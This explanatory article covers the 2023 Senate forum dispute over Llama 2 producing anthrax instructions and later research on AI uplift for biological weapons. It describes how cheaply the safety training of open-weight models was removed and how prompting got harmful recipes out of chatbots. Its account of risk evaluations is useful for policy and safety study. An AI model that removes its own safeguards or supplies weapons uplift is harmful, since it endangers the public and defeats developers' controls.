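# Tristan Harris, Mark Zuckerberg and the dispute over Llama 2 and anthrax at the Senate's AI forum of September 2023

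## The Senate forum, the two speakers and Llama 2

On 13 September 2023, at a closed US Senate meeting on artificial intelligence, the technology critic Tristan Harris said that his team had removed the safety training from Llama 2, a language model Meta had released that July, and that the model had then given them instructions for a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone could find such information on the internet. Attendees later said the weapon was anthrax. Both statements can be true, since a model can provide dangerous information that is also available online. The two men disagreed over how much that matters, and so over whether a company should let the public download a powerful AI model at all.

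Anthrax is a serious disease of livestock and people, caused by a spore-forming bacterium. It does not normally spread from person to person. In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing the spores to news organisations and the offices of two US senators, and five people died.

### Nine closed forums

The meeting was the first of nine "AI Insight Forums" that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, convened between September and December 2023 with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. He had announced the series in June. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, Schumer argued that ordinary committee hearings would not be enough, because Congress had almost no legislative history on AI and even experts were unsure which questions lawmakers should ask. He also thought hearings, with their opening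 statements and five minutes of unrelated questions from each member, were too slow for a technology that would change before any bill was ready. He wanted developers, executives, scientists, union leaders and sceptics to argue with one another before the committees wrote the laws. The speech also raised the subject of the later clash, how to balance private AI systems against open ones.

The first forum had the most famous guests. Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023) lists Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Arvind Krishna of IBM among them, along with the heads of the Writers Guild of America West, the American Federation of Teachers, the AFL-CIO union federation and the Motion Picture Association. Michigan Public counted 22 experts, while a senator who was there spoke afterwards of 26 panellists.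 Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, reported that the only academic invited was Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies algorithmic bias. None of the participants named in the press was a biologist by profession, so nobody there was well placed to judge whether a set of instructions for a biological weapon would work.

Schumer ran the three-hour morning session. Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choosing, and a group discussion followed. After an hour's break, Rounds took over the questioning, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Press Herald. All 100 senators were invited. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) put the turnout at more than 65, an unusual number for a day-long event. Schumer had said in July that senators and their staff would "just listen", VentureBeat reported.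 During the morning session, individual senators could submit questions in writing but could not ask them aloud, according to The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*.

Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, attended and objected to the arrangement. She called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law, and asked why the organisers had shut out even the press. She also objected to having to stay silent, telling reporters, "The people of Massachusetts did not send me here not to ask questions." Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, stayed away and described the event as a giant cocktail party for big tech. Other senators were less critical, including Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, who did not see why the meeting had to be private but found it helpful.

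The organisers closed the doors because they hoped for franker talk and less of the grandstanding that cameras encourage. The Press Herald account describes a generally cordial room. The closed session left no public transcript, and Miller notes that little is known about the day beyond official statements, remarks to reporters and leaks. One attendee who described the morning to the Associated Press asked for anonymity because of the forum's rules (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*).

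The first forum was meant to frame the questions in general terms. Schumer asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and every participant raised a hand, though this did not commit them to any particular policy. The subjects Harris and Zuckerberg had touched on got more time later in the series. Open models were a listed topic at the second forum, on 24 October. Nuclear and biological weapons came up at the eighth, on 6 December, where the guests included Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that assesses biological risks. Miller and Hendrix (2024) recount in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* that the whole series involved more than 150 experts and led to a Senate policy roadmap in May 2024.

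### Harris and Zuckerberg

Tristan Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against the social harms of digital products. He had been a design ethicist at Google and was widely known from *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary about social media. By 2023 he had turned much of his attention to AI. Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'* reports that he told Fox News Digital on the sidelines of the forum that AI could threaten humanity's existence if it stayed on its current path. He was trained in computing, not biology, and his team had run the test he described to the senators.

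Zuckerberg founded Facebook and runs its parent company, Meta. Of the heads of large American technology companies at the forum, he was the only one whose firm was releasing its leading language models for anyone to download. OpenAI and Google kept theirs on their own servers. He had some sympathisers there. A list of guests that CDIA, a trade association for consumer data companies, drew from news accounts includes Clem Delangue, whose company Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models, and Krishna of IBM had come to speak for open AI innovation. But in September 2023, a complaint about a downloadable American model was in practice a complaint about Meta. In *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, prepared for the meeting, Zuckerberg (2023) defended open release but added that Meta was not zealous about it.

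### What Meta released

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Everything it has learned is stored in its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. A model whose weights anyone can download is an *open-weight* model. In 2023 most people, including both men at the forum, called such models "open source", though the term fits loosely because Meta published Llama 2's weights but not its training text.

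A *hosted* model runs only on its developer's machines. Someone who uses ChatGPT sends a question to OpenAI and receives an answer, but never has a copy of the model. OpenAI can therefore filter what goes in and out, watch for abuse, close an account, repair a weakness, or withdraw the model. A developer can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computer. If an open-weight model has a flaw, the developer can publish a better version, but the old copies still work.

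*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper in which Meta presented the model, describes a family of models released in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Meta trained them on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of publicly available text. Training the largest took about 1.7 million hours of computing on specialised processors, which people who download the finished weights don't have to pay for. Meta also trained a 34-billion-weight version but held it back because it had not had time to *red-team* the model sufficiently (test it by deliberately trying to make it cause harm).

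Llama 2 was strong for a downloadable model of its time but well short of the best hosted model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68.9 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 70.0 and its GPT-4 scored 86.4.

Each size came as a base model, trained only to predict text, and as Llama 2-Chat, which had further training, called fine-tuning, to behave as a helpful assistant. Part of that was *safety fine-tuning*, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Hired annotators first wrote prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour, on subjects ranging from terrorism and theft to unqualified medical advice, along with safe answers, and Touvron and colleagues trained the model on these examples. Next, the annotators compared several of the model's own answers to such prompts and picked the safest. The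 researchers used these choices to train a second model to score answers for safety, then trained Llama 2-Chat to produce answers that scored higher. Finally, they put an instruction to be safe and responsible in front of risky prompts, collected the more careful answers that resulted, and trained the model to give those answers without the instruction.

In one example from the paper, an early version of the model was asked for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars and wrote a plausible plea from a traveller who had lost everything in a robbery. The finished version declined and explained why such emails are wrong. Adding more safety examples greatly improved the model's handling of hostile prompts and barely changed its average helpfulness.

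This training changes how the model responds to requests without deleting what it learned from two trillion tokens of text. Since fine-tuning is only more training, someone who holds the weights can train the model again to answer, which weakens the refusals but leaves most of the knowledge in place. A downloader could also start from the base model, which never had the refusal training; Touvron and colleagues advised anyone deploying it to add safeguards first. Zuckerberg's prepared remarks listed Meta's protections: choosing the training data, red-teaming, fine-tuning, and extra filters that cloud companies would add to the versions most people would use. Those filters run on the cloud companies' servers, so a downloaded copy does not include them. Meta also had a policy prohibiting certain uses, but it could not stop someone willing to ignore it.

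### The earlier leak

Senators had already complained about Llama 2's predecessor. In February 2023 Meta offered the first LLaMA to researchers whose applications it approved. Within days someone put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it. On 6 June Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the Judiciary subcommittee on technology, wrote to Zuckerberg about it. They asked what risk assessment Meta had made before the release, what it had done to stop the weights from spreading, and whether it had any rule for deciding that a model was too capable to make public (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2023).

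The senators had run, or at least cited, a test of their own in which ChatGPT refused to write a note from a stranger posing as someone's son and begging for money, but LLaMA wrote it. In their letter, they acknowledged that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect, and that closed systems may entrench a few large firms. Their main point was that a developer can update a hosted model when people abuse it, but an open model, once released, stays available to abusers permanently. They listed harms such as fraud, spam, malware, harassment and self-harm, but did not mention biological weapons among them.

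Six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2, this time to the general public and for commercial use as well as research. The chat version now refused the kind of request that the senators had complained about. Meta had released the weights itself, so a leak was no longer the issue. The remaining question was whether the refusals gave much protection when people who downloaded the model could remove them.

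### Uplift and marginal risk

Two terms from later research help in judging what Harris and Zuckerberg said. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already had. It is calculated the same way for a harmless task. Suppose 200 people who have never baked try to make croissants. 100 of them have cookbooks and a search engine, and 40 succeed. The other 100 have the same tools plus a chatbot, and 55 succeed. The chatbot's uplift is 15 percentage points. If only 40 people in each group had succeeded, the uplift would be zero, even if every recipe the chatbot gave was correct.

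*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond that already posed by search engines, books and other models. It depends on uplift, how many people would attempt the harmful act, and how bad the result would be, so a small uplift can matter where a single success could kill many people.

In these terms, Harris's report that the model would answer was about the group with the chatbot, while Zuckerberg's reply was about the group without it. Neither man gave the senators a measurement of the difference, which depends heavily on what the comparison group may use. People who already have last year's downloadable model have less to gain from a new one than people who have only a search engine.

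## What witnesses say the two men said

Three news organisations reported the exchange from anonymous sources, and each gives a different version of Zuckerberg's reply. In one, he said the information was on the internet. In another, he said it was on YouTube, and in the third, he found it with a Google search. The reports also differ on what Harris's team had done to Llama 2 and whether people in the room found the argument alarming or funny.

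### The reports of September 2023

The Washington Post published the first account on the day of the forum, in the article that the Press Herald reprinted. According to the Post, Harris told the room that his team had needed only $800 and a few hours to strip Meta's safety controls off Llama 2, and that the model then answered prompts with instructions for developing a biological weapon. The Post did not name the weapon. Zuckerberg retorted that anyone could find that information on the internet.

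The Post attributed its account of Zuckerberg's reply to two people familiar with the meeting, who asked for anonymity because the session was closed. It gave no separate source for its sentence about Harris. The same two people may have supplied that information, or it may have come from Harris's side, since the article also quotes a statement from him.

The Post presented the clash as part of a wider disagreement over open-source models, which it described as lacking the restrictions that Google and OpenAI put on their systems. That description was not quite accurate for Llama 2, which had safety controls that Harris's team removed. Altman took a middle position, telling reporters that day that some open-source releases were fine, but that there might be future models that "we may not want to" release that way, and people would have to evaluate them as they went.

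Kali Hays and Bryan Metzger of Business Insider published a longer account the following week. Their sources for the exchange were two senators who were present and another person familiar with the forum. In their version, Harris said he had recently had engineers take Llama 2 for a "test drive", and that after some prompting it produced a detailed walkthrough for making weaponized anthrax. Zuckerberg tried to play this down. Both senators recalled him saying that anyone looking for such a guide could find one on YouTube. Harris answered that such guides do not come up on YouTube, and that even if they did, they would lack the detail and guidance a model as powerful as Llama 2 could give.

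Harris's rejoinder changes the argument, but the Post's account omits it. His second point was that even if the information was already public, the model still added something to it. This was a claim about marginal risk, and a senator or another guest would naturally have asked for evidence, but apparently no one did. All three sources told Hays and Metzger that there was little in-depth discussion of the subject. One senator said, "It was, 'Ok, next speaker,' it moved right along."

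A senator also described the exchange as one of the few moments of the day that caught people's attention, because 24 of the 26 panellists had said much the same thing about protecting innovation while adding safeguards. The two descriptions could both be accurate, since a startling claim in a session of three-minute speeches could get a reaction and still be dropped a minute later. Miller's compilation of what attendees and senators said about the forum lists its topics as elections, high-risk uses of AI, jobs and national security, with no separate entry for biological weapons or open models.

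Hays and Metzger also spoke to two people familiar with Meta, neither of whom was surprised. One of them said that every language model of a certain size would do this "unless you kneecap it for certain things", and that companies restrict products such as ChatGPT in this way, as opposed to open-source releases. This makes Harris's claim more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the person was talking about language models in general and did not claim to have seen what Llama 2 wrote for Harris's engineers. The remark is also somewhat at odds with the safety training Meta had given Llama 2-Chat.

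Readers who discussed the Insider story online split much as the two men had. One thought Llama 2 almost certainly couldn't give accurate instructions that were hard to get elsewhere, because any it had picked up were probably all over the internet already. Another strongly disagreed, arguing that a model saves an attacker the work of piecing together instructions from different places and judging which strangers on a forum to believe.

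### What Harris and Meta said publicly

Harris confirmed part of the story under his own name. In the statement the Post quoted, he complained that Meta, by releasing the model, had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe.'" His objection to one company deciding alone does not depend on whether the anthrax instructions were any good.

On 18 September, Harris and his co-founder Aza Raskin, who had also been an invited speaker, discussed the forum on their podcast. The description of the episode, Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), lists among its subjects how it felt to criticise Meta's language model in front of Zuckerberg. Harris's own organisation therefore confirms the confrontation, and this is the best evidence for it that does not depend on an unnamed person. The description does not mention anthrax or Zuckerberg's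 answer.

The Center also attached a correction to the episode. Harris had said that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, couldn't find vulnerabilities in computer code. It could, though GPT-4 was far better at it. The error doesn't concern Llama 2, but it shows that Harris dropped a qualification when simplifying a technical result for a general audience. He could have done the same in a three-minute speech to senators.

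Harris's other interviews from that week covered broader matters. Steven Overly interviewed him and Raskin for Politico's podcast episode *How to confront the 'AI dilemma'* (2023), also dated 18 September. The episode's summary is about how quickly Washington needs to act. Speaking to Fox Business' sister outlet at the forum, Harris gave a different example of a dangerous capability, software that can copy a voice from three seconds of audio and use it to fool a bank or a grandmother. He argued that when one company releases something like this, its competitors have to follow. Meta's release of Llama 2 would have been an example, but he did not use it in the published interview.

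Zuckerberg's side of the exchange has less support, because every version of his reply comes from somebody else. His prepared remarks don't show how he answered Harris, and Meta declined to comment to both the Post and Business Insider. Those refusals are weak evidence that the gist of the reported reply is right, since Meta would have had a strong motive to object to a false report that its chief executive had dismissed concerns about biological weapons. But companies decline to comment for many reasons.

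Few other attendees spoke about the day on the record. Miller mentions Harris, Raskin and Maya Wiley, head of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, as attendees who spoke about it publicly.

### The Google search and the laughter

Politico returned to the exchange in March 2024, and the financial news site Benzinga summarized its story in *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees*. According to Benzinga, Harris warned a private hearing that Meta's safeguards were far too lax and that its open-source technology could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Zuckerberg "quickly debunked" him by finding the same information through a simple Google search, and the people present burst out laughing. "It wasn't the slam dunk Harris thought it would be," an unnamed official said.

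Benzinga gave no date for this hearing, but it was almost certainly the forum of 13 September. The summary puts Musk and Sundar Pichai at the same meeting, and both attended the first forum. The hearing could not have been a later forum, because Harris and Zuckerberg each attended only one of the nine. Miller counted only two speakers who attended more than one, and the attendance lists show that they were Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO.

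It is much less clear that Zuckerberg searched for anything during the meeting. Benzinga's wording suggests he did, but the Post reported only that he said people could find the information, and Business Insider reported that he said where. The two senators who spoke to Hays and Metzger did so within days of the forum. If they had seen Zuckerberg look up a biological weapon in front of most of the Senate, they would probably have mentioned it, and the two reporters would probably have included it. Harris's reply would also have been odd if Zuckerberg had just produced a guide. More likely, Zuckerberg said a search would turn up the information, and someone retelling it later wrongly said he had done the search. According to a notice on Benzinga's article, an AI tool helped produce it before editors reviewed it, so its exact wording deserves little weight.

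The investors' version also lost detail. It replaced Llama 2 with "Meta AI" and anthrax with bioweapons in general, and it omitted the $800 and Harris's answer about YouTube. The result was a short comic story about an activist with an exaggerated fear and an executive who rebutted it, and Benzinga went on to call Zuckerberg "sharp at comebacks". The story is easy to repeat, and anyone who already thought warnings about AI were overblown could use it as an example.

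But a search could have shown at most that Llama 2 was not the only source, which would not have debunked what Harris said. To show even that, someone would have had to compare the search results with the model's answer and check that they covered the same steps equally well. No one does this in any of the three versions.

### Stripped safeguards or ordinary prompting

The Post and Business Insider disagree over method, which matters more for policy than the discrepancy between YouTube and Google. The Post says Harris's team removed the safety controls. Business Insider says engineers got the answer "after some prompting", which could mean that they only rephrased their questions until the model answered.

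If the team did only that, the weakness they found also existed in hosted models. Hays and Metzger mention a user who, earlier in 2023, got a recipe for napalm out of a chatbot built with ChatGPT. Meta could have responded by training the next version to refuse more reliably. If the team instead trained the model to stop refusing, more reliable refusals would not have helped, because another team could remove those too. In that case, Harris's example would have been an objection to releasing weights at all, which is how he seems to have meant it.

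The two accounts can be reconciled, because the engineers may have stripped the controls first and then prompted the altered model, which the Post says "responded to prompts". A witness without a technical background might well remember the anthrax and forget how the team had prepared the model. The $800 also suggests that the engineers altered the model. Putting questions to a free model costs very little, whereas a bill of that size for a few hours' work sounds like rented computing time for further training. It is also an odd detail for a witness to make up. The Post's version is probably more accurate, though no named person in these reports vouches for it.

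### How far the witnesses agree

In all three versions, Harris told the senators that Meta's model could help someone make a biological weapon, and Zuckerberg answered that the information was already public. He does not dispute the test in any of them. He may have believed it, or he may have been unable to check it on the spot and chosen a reply that did not depend on whether it was true.

The evidence that anthrax and YouTube were mentioned is fairly good. Two senators who attended gave Business Insider the same account soon after the meeting, and YouTube is a specific detail. Someone who heard "YouTube" might easily repeat it as "the internet", and by the following March it could have become Google, but a change in the other direction is harder to imagine. However, there may be fewer witnesses than there appear to be. The Post's two sources and Politico's official could all be among Business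 Insider's three sources, so everything the press reported may come from only three people.

The witnesses' accounts are less reliable on the mood. Hays and Metzger called the exchange testy, while in Benzinga's summary the room laughed. Both could be true, since more than 65 senators were present and a sharp reply can amuse people who think it fair and annoy those who don't. The evidence for the laughter is weaker, because it was reported six months later and the official's quoted words don't mention it. Those words give an opinion of how well Harris did, and such opinions depend on what the witness already thought of open models. Readers can't allow for this because the sources are unnamed.

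None of the witnesses could confirm that the instructions were accurate. Harris was describing his engineers' work, and there is no account of him showing the model's answer to the senators or giving it to anyone who could assess it. If the answer was accurate, he had good reason to keep it private. At the same forum, the Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji warned against reading too much into a model's impressive result. She said that GPT-4 had done well on the entrance exam for American medical schools, but that this did not make it suitable for medical use, and that someone would have to evaluate it in a healthcare setting first. There is no record of anyone asking for a comparable test of the anthrax instructions.

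## Whether a model adds anything to what is already online

Harris told the senators that his engineers had stripped Llama 2's safeguards for $800 and obtained instructions for a biological weapon. This would show that Meta had made an attack more likely only if people can remove the safeguards cheaply, the answers they then get are accurate, and those answers help more than a search engine would. His demonstration addresses only the first condition, which Simon Lermen and colleagues confirmed in October 2023 when they reported undoing the safety training of Llama 2-Chat for less than $200.

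A model that no longer refuses questions will also answer those it can't answer well, and its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones.

### If the recipe is public

The reader of the Business Insider story who doubted Harris's claim had expanded on Zuckerberg's reply, arguing that Llama 2 either was repeating public material or had probably got the hard parts wrong, and that it wasn't much of a danger in either case.

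The reader who thought Llama 2 would get hard material wrong cited testimony by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 25 July 2023 Amodei told Blumenthal's subcommittee that some steps in making a biological weapon required knowledge that people couldn't find on Google or in textbooks. He said AI systems could already supply some of this knowledge, but "incompletely and unreliably". The reader inferred that if Anthropic's models couldn't do this reliably, Llama 2, which was weaker, almost certainly couldn't. Another reader thought this was only moderate evidence.

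Amodei's testimony weakened both men's arguments. It contradicted the idea that everything an attacker needs is already online, but it also suggested that Llama 2 was unlikely to be able to supply the rest. Amodei also said there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI systems would "fill in all the missing pieces" and let many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. That period ended in July 2026.

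The usual reply to the dilemma, which a second reader also gave, is that a model helps by gathering and sorting scattered facts even if it adds no new ones. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies pandemic risks, made this point in Transformer's February 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. He saw a stark difference between getting a synthesised answer to a typed question and searching for the pieces yourself, probably without success. This difference matters most for attackers who are not very capable, and several people in the online discussion thought that most terrorists fit that description.

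But sorting helps only if the model sorts correctly. Someone who can't judge strangers' comments on a forum can't judge a model's answer either, and a mistake stated confidently could delay an attacker by months. Whether the saving outweighs the errors depends on the model and the user, and only a comparison with a group that uses search alone can show whether it does.

### The first studies

The best-known early study of Llama 2 did not test whether the model added anything to what was already online. In autumn 2023 the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues held a hackathon at which 17 participants, pretending to have openly malicious aims, tried to find out how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. They questioned an ordinary copy of Llama 2's largest version and a copy whose safeguards the researchers had removed. The ordinary copy usually refused, but the altered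 one gave some participants nearly all the key information.

When participants failed to get an important piece of information, the researchers questioned the altered model themselves to see whether it could provide the answer. They wrote that the model could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes "if that user can recognize and ignore inaccurate responses". A novice would find that hard, and the participants had wasted considerable time on invented facts and citations.

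*Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, reviewed the biological research that a policy paper had cited in favour of restricting open models, and concluded that none of it was good evidence for doing so. The hackathon had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not show that Llama 2 had added anything. When another critic made the same objection, a co-author of the hackathon paper largely conceded the point about Llama 2. The co-author thought the model probably helped more than a search did, but was quite uncertain because it also misled people. The paper's main concern was future models, whose safeguards would be just as easy to remove. The co-author added that a model might also lead more people to try, by showing them that biology was a feasible way to do harm.

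Three studies in 2024 included the missing control group. At RAND, an American research institute, Christopher Mouton and colleagues had small teams plan a biological attack over several weeks, some using only the internet and others also using one of two language models. Experts judged the plans made with one model slightly more workable than the internet-only plans, and those made with the other slightly less workable. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain it. The models had their safeguards on and often refused to help, so the result is weak evidence about an altered Llama 2.

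OpenAI avoided refusals by giving participants a research version of GPT-4. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with access to the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a test described in its July 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta gave teams of two people six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Meta found that teams using Llama 3 and the internet did not do significantly better than teams using the internet alone. It judged the risk of release to be low, but did not publish the scores.

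Zuckerberg could fairly have cited all three studies, but they were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the models they tested are now far out of date.

### Written tests since 2025

In spring 2025 SecureBio and its partners introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment, meant to be hard to answer by searching. Candidates must pick out every correct statement from a list, and expert virologists with internet access score about 22 per cent. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of the experts, even on questions in their own specialities. The newest models do better still. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's latest model scored about 61 per cent, with its biological filters off and refused questions excluded.

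A high score shows that a model knows the answer but not that a person could get it out of the model, so developers also ran trials with people. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the one Anthropic held before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In Anthropic's published results, the group with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the control group. Anthropic then released the model under stricter protections. It said this was a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific education.

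*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) made a much broader comparison on written tasks. Novices worked through eight sets of difficult biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. With models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also taken four of the tests without AI, and the novices with models did better than them on three. Almost 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models, even though the safeguards were on.

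The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Most of the tests also relied on just ten people without scientific backgrounds, who alternated between using a model and not. But the gap between their results with and without models is too large for these weaknesses to explain. By mid-2025, a model helped a novice with written problems much more than a search did.

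However, the models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them, so the novices missed some of the available help by asking poor questions or rejecting good answers.

### The laboratory trial

Making a biological weapon takes laboratory work as well as a written plan. A researcher who co-wrote the study of the largest laboratory trial explained, in a piece for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), that AI models' strong test scores had left it unclear whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them. The nonprofit Active Site therefore recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with every AI tool blocked, and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that screen biological questions.

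The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, using a harmless virus. They knew the goal of each task but had no instructions, and they chose their own materials from an inventory. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that almost everyone failed to complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with models and 55 per cent without, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated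 that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean models lowered the chance, to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, which suggests that models gave some help even when people did not finish.

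The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that the experts and practised forecasters it surveyed had overestimated success in both groups. They had expected 27 per cent to finish with models and 12 per cent without.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This gives some support to the answer that two senators remembered Zuckerberg giving, though not in the sense he meant. The videos helped people learn ordinary laboratory technique, which is easier to see than to read about, but did not explain how to make a weapon.

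### Why the results differ

Zhang's and Hong's participants were mostly novices using models of the same generation, yet one study measured a fourfold improvement and the other an uncertain one of about 40 per cent. A common explanation for the difference is *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn through laboratory work and find hard to put into words. A model can describe how healthy cells look, but a beginner still has to recognise them and keep them free of contamination. Graders can give a written plan full marks without anyone carrying it out.

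Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object that this term covers very different skills. They and their SecureBio colleagues say that a beginner can learn manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes, within weeks, even unsupervised, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard. But hardly anyone completed the whole core sequence in eight weeks, so learning individual techniques was not enough.

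The models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks from a task that involved joining pieces of DNA. Before touching any equipment, participants had to choose the right pieces, which required reading and calculation. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, which seemed to show that poor manual skill was the obstacle. But many had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. Judging by what people used in their last attempt, Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 per cent, about twice the rate implied by the original count.

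The people who chose well may also have been more careful workers, so better advice might not have brought the others up to their level. Still, much of the failure happened at a stage where a better model could help, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions better. Test questions supply the relevant facts in an expert's vocabulary, whereas a novice at a bench has to notice what matters and describe it, and may not recognise a wrong answer. Some of the gap between the written and laboratory results should therefore close as models improve, but the part that depends on practice will close more slowly.

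### Amodei's forecast falls due

Later trials at Anthropic have mostly involved trained people. According to the company, access to Claude Opus 4.5 nearly doubled the scores of biologists with doctorates on a written virology task. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

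Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a harmless exercise on protecting crops from a plant disease. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist, which suggests that the model made up for missing specialist knowledge. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI, but no group did the exercise without the model to test that estimate.

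The card's findings on weapons are more mixed. Five teams of three wrote scenarios for a catastrophic biological attack and rated the model's help as moderate to high at most stages, and lowest for acquiring and producing the agent. Reviewers who tested the plans found critical gaps in all of them. They also found that the model favoured needlessly complicated designs and occasionally made mistakes that would ruin the work if nobody caught them. Anthropic reports that the model gave significant uplift in the chemical trial compared with a group that had only the internet, but it gives no such comparison for the biological trial.

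In August 2026 Anthropic made a stronger claim about a newer model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else", the opposite of what Zuckerberg told the forum about Llama 2. The announcement does not include the assessments behind this claim, and a company that sells AI may gain from describing its product as powerful. But Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate paying customers, which suggests it took the risk seriously. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the company's risk assessment for Mythos 5.1, has urged Anthropic to run larger human trials and commission independent assessments.

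Amodei's forecast has therefore come partly true. Models now provide much of the knowledge he described as hard to find, and his company treats several of them as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. In biology at least, the published trials don't show a model supplying all the missing pieces, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described a laboratory trial with newer models as yet to come. Even a large uplift wouldn't translate directly into attacks, since few people want to carry one out. The forecasters thought that if a repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double.

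### Models anyone can download

Most of these results come from hosted models, whose developers can filter questions about biology. Harris's complaint was about a model without that protection, and open-weight models have become much better since Llama 2. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), its larger version scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best hosted model on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become if malicious users had it, and found that it still fell short of o3 overall.

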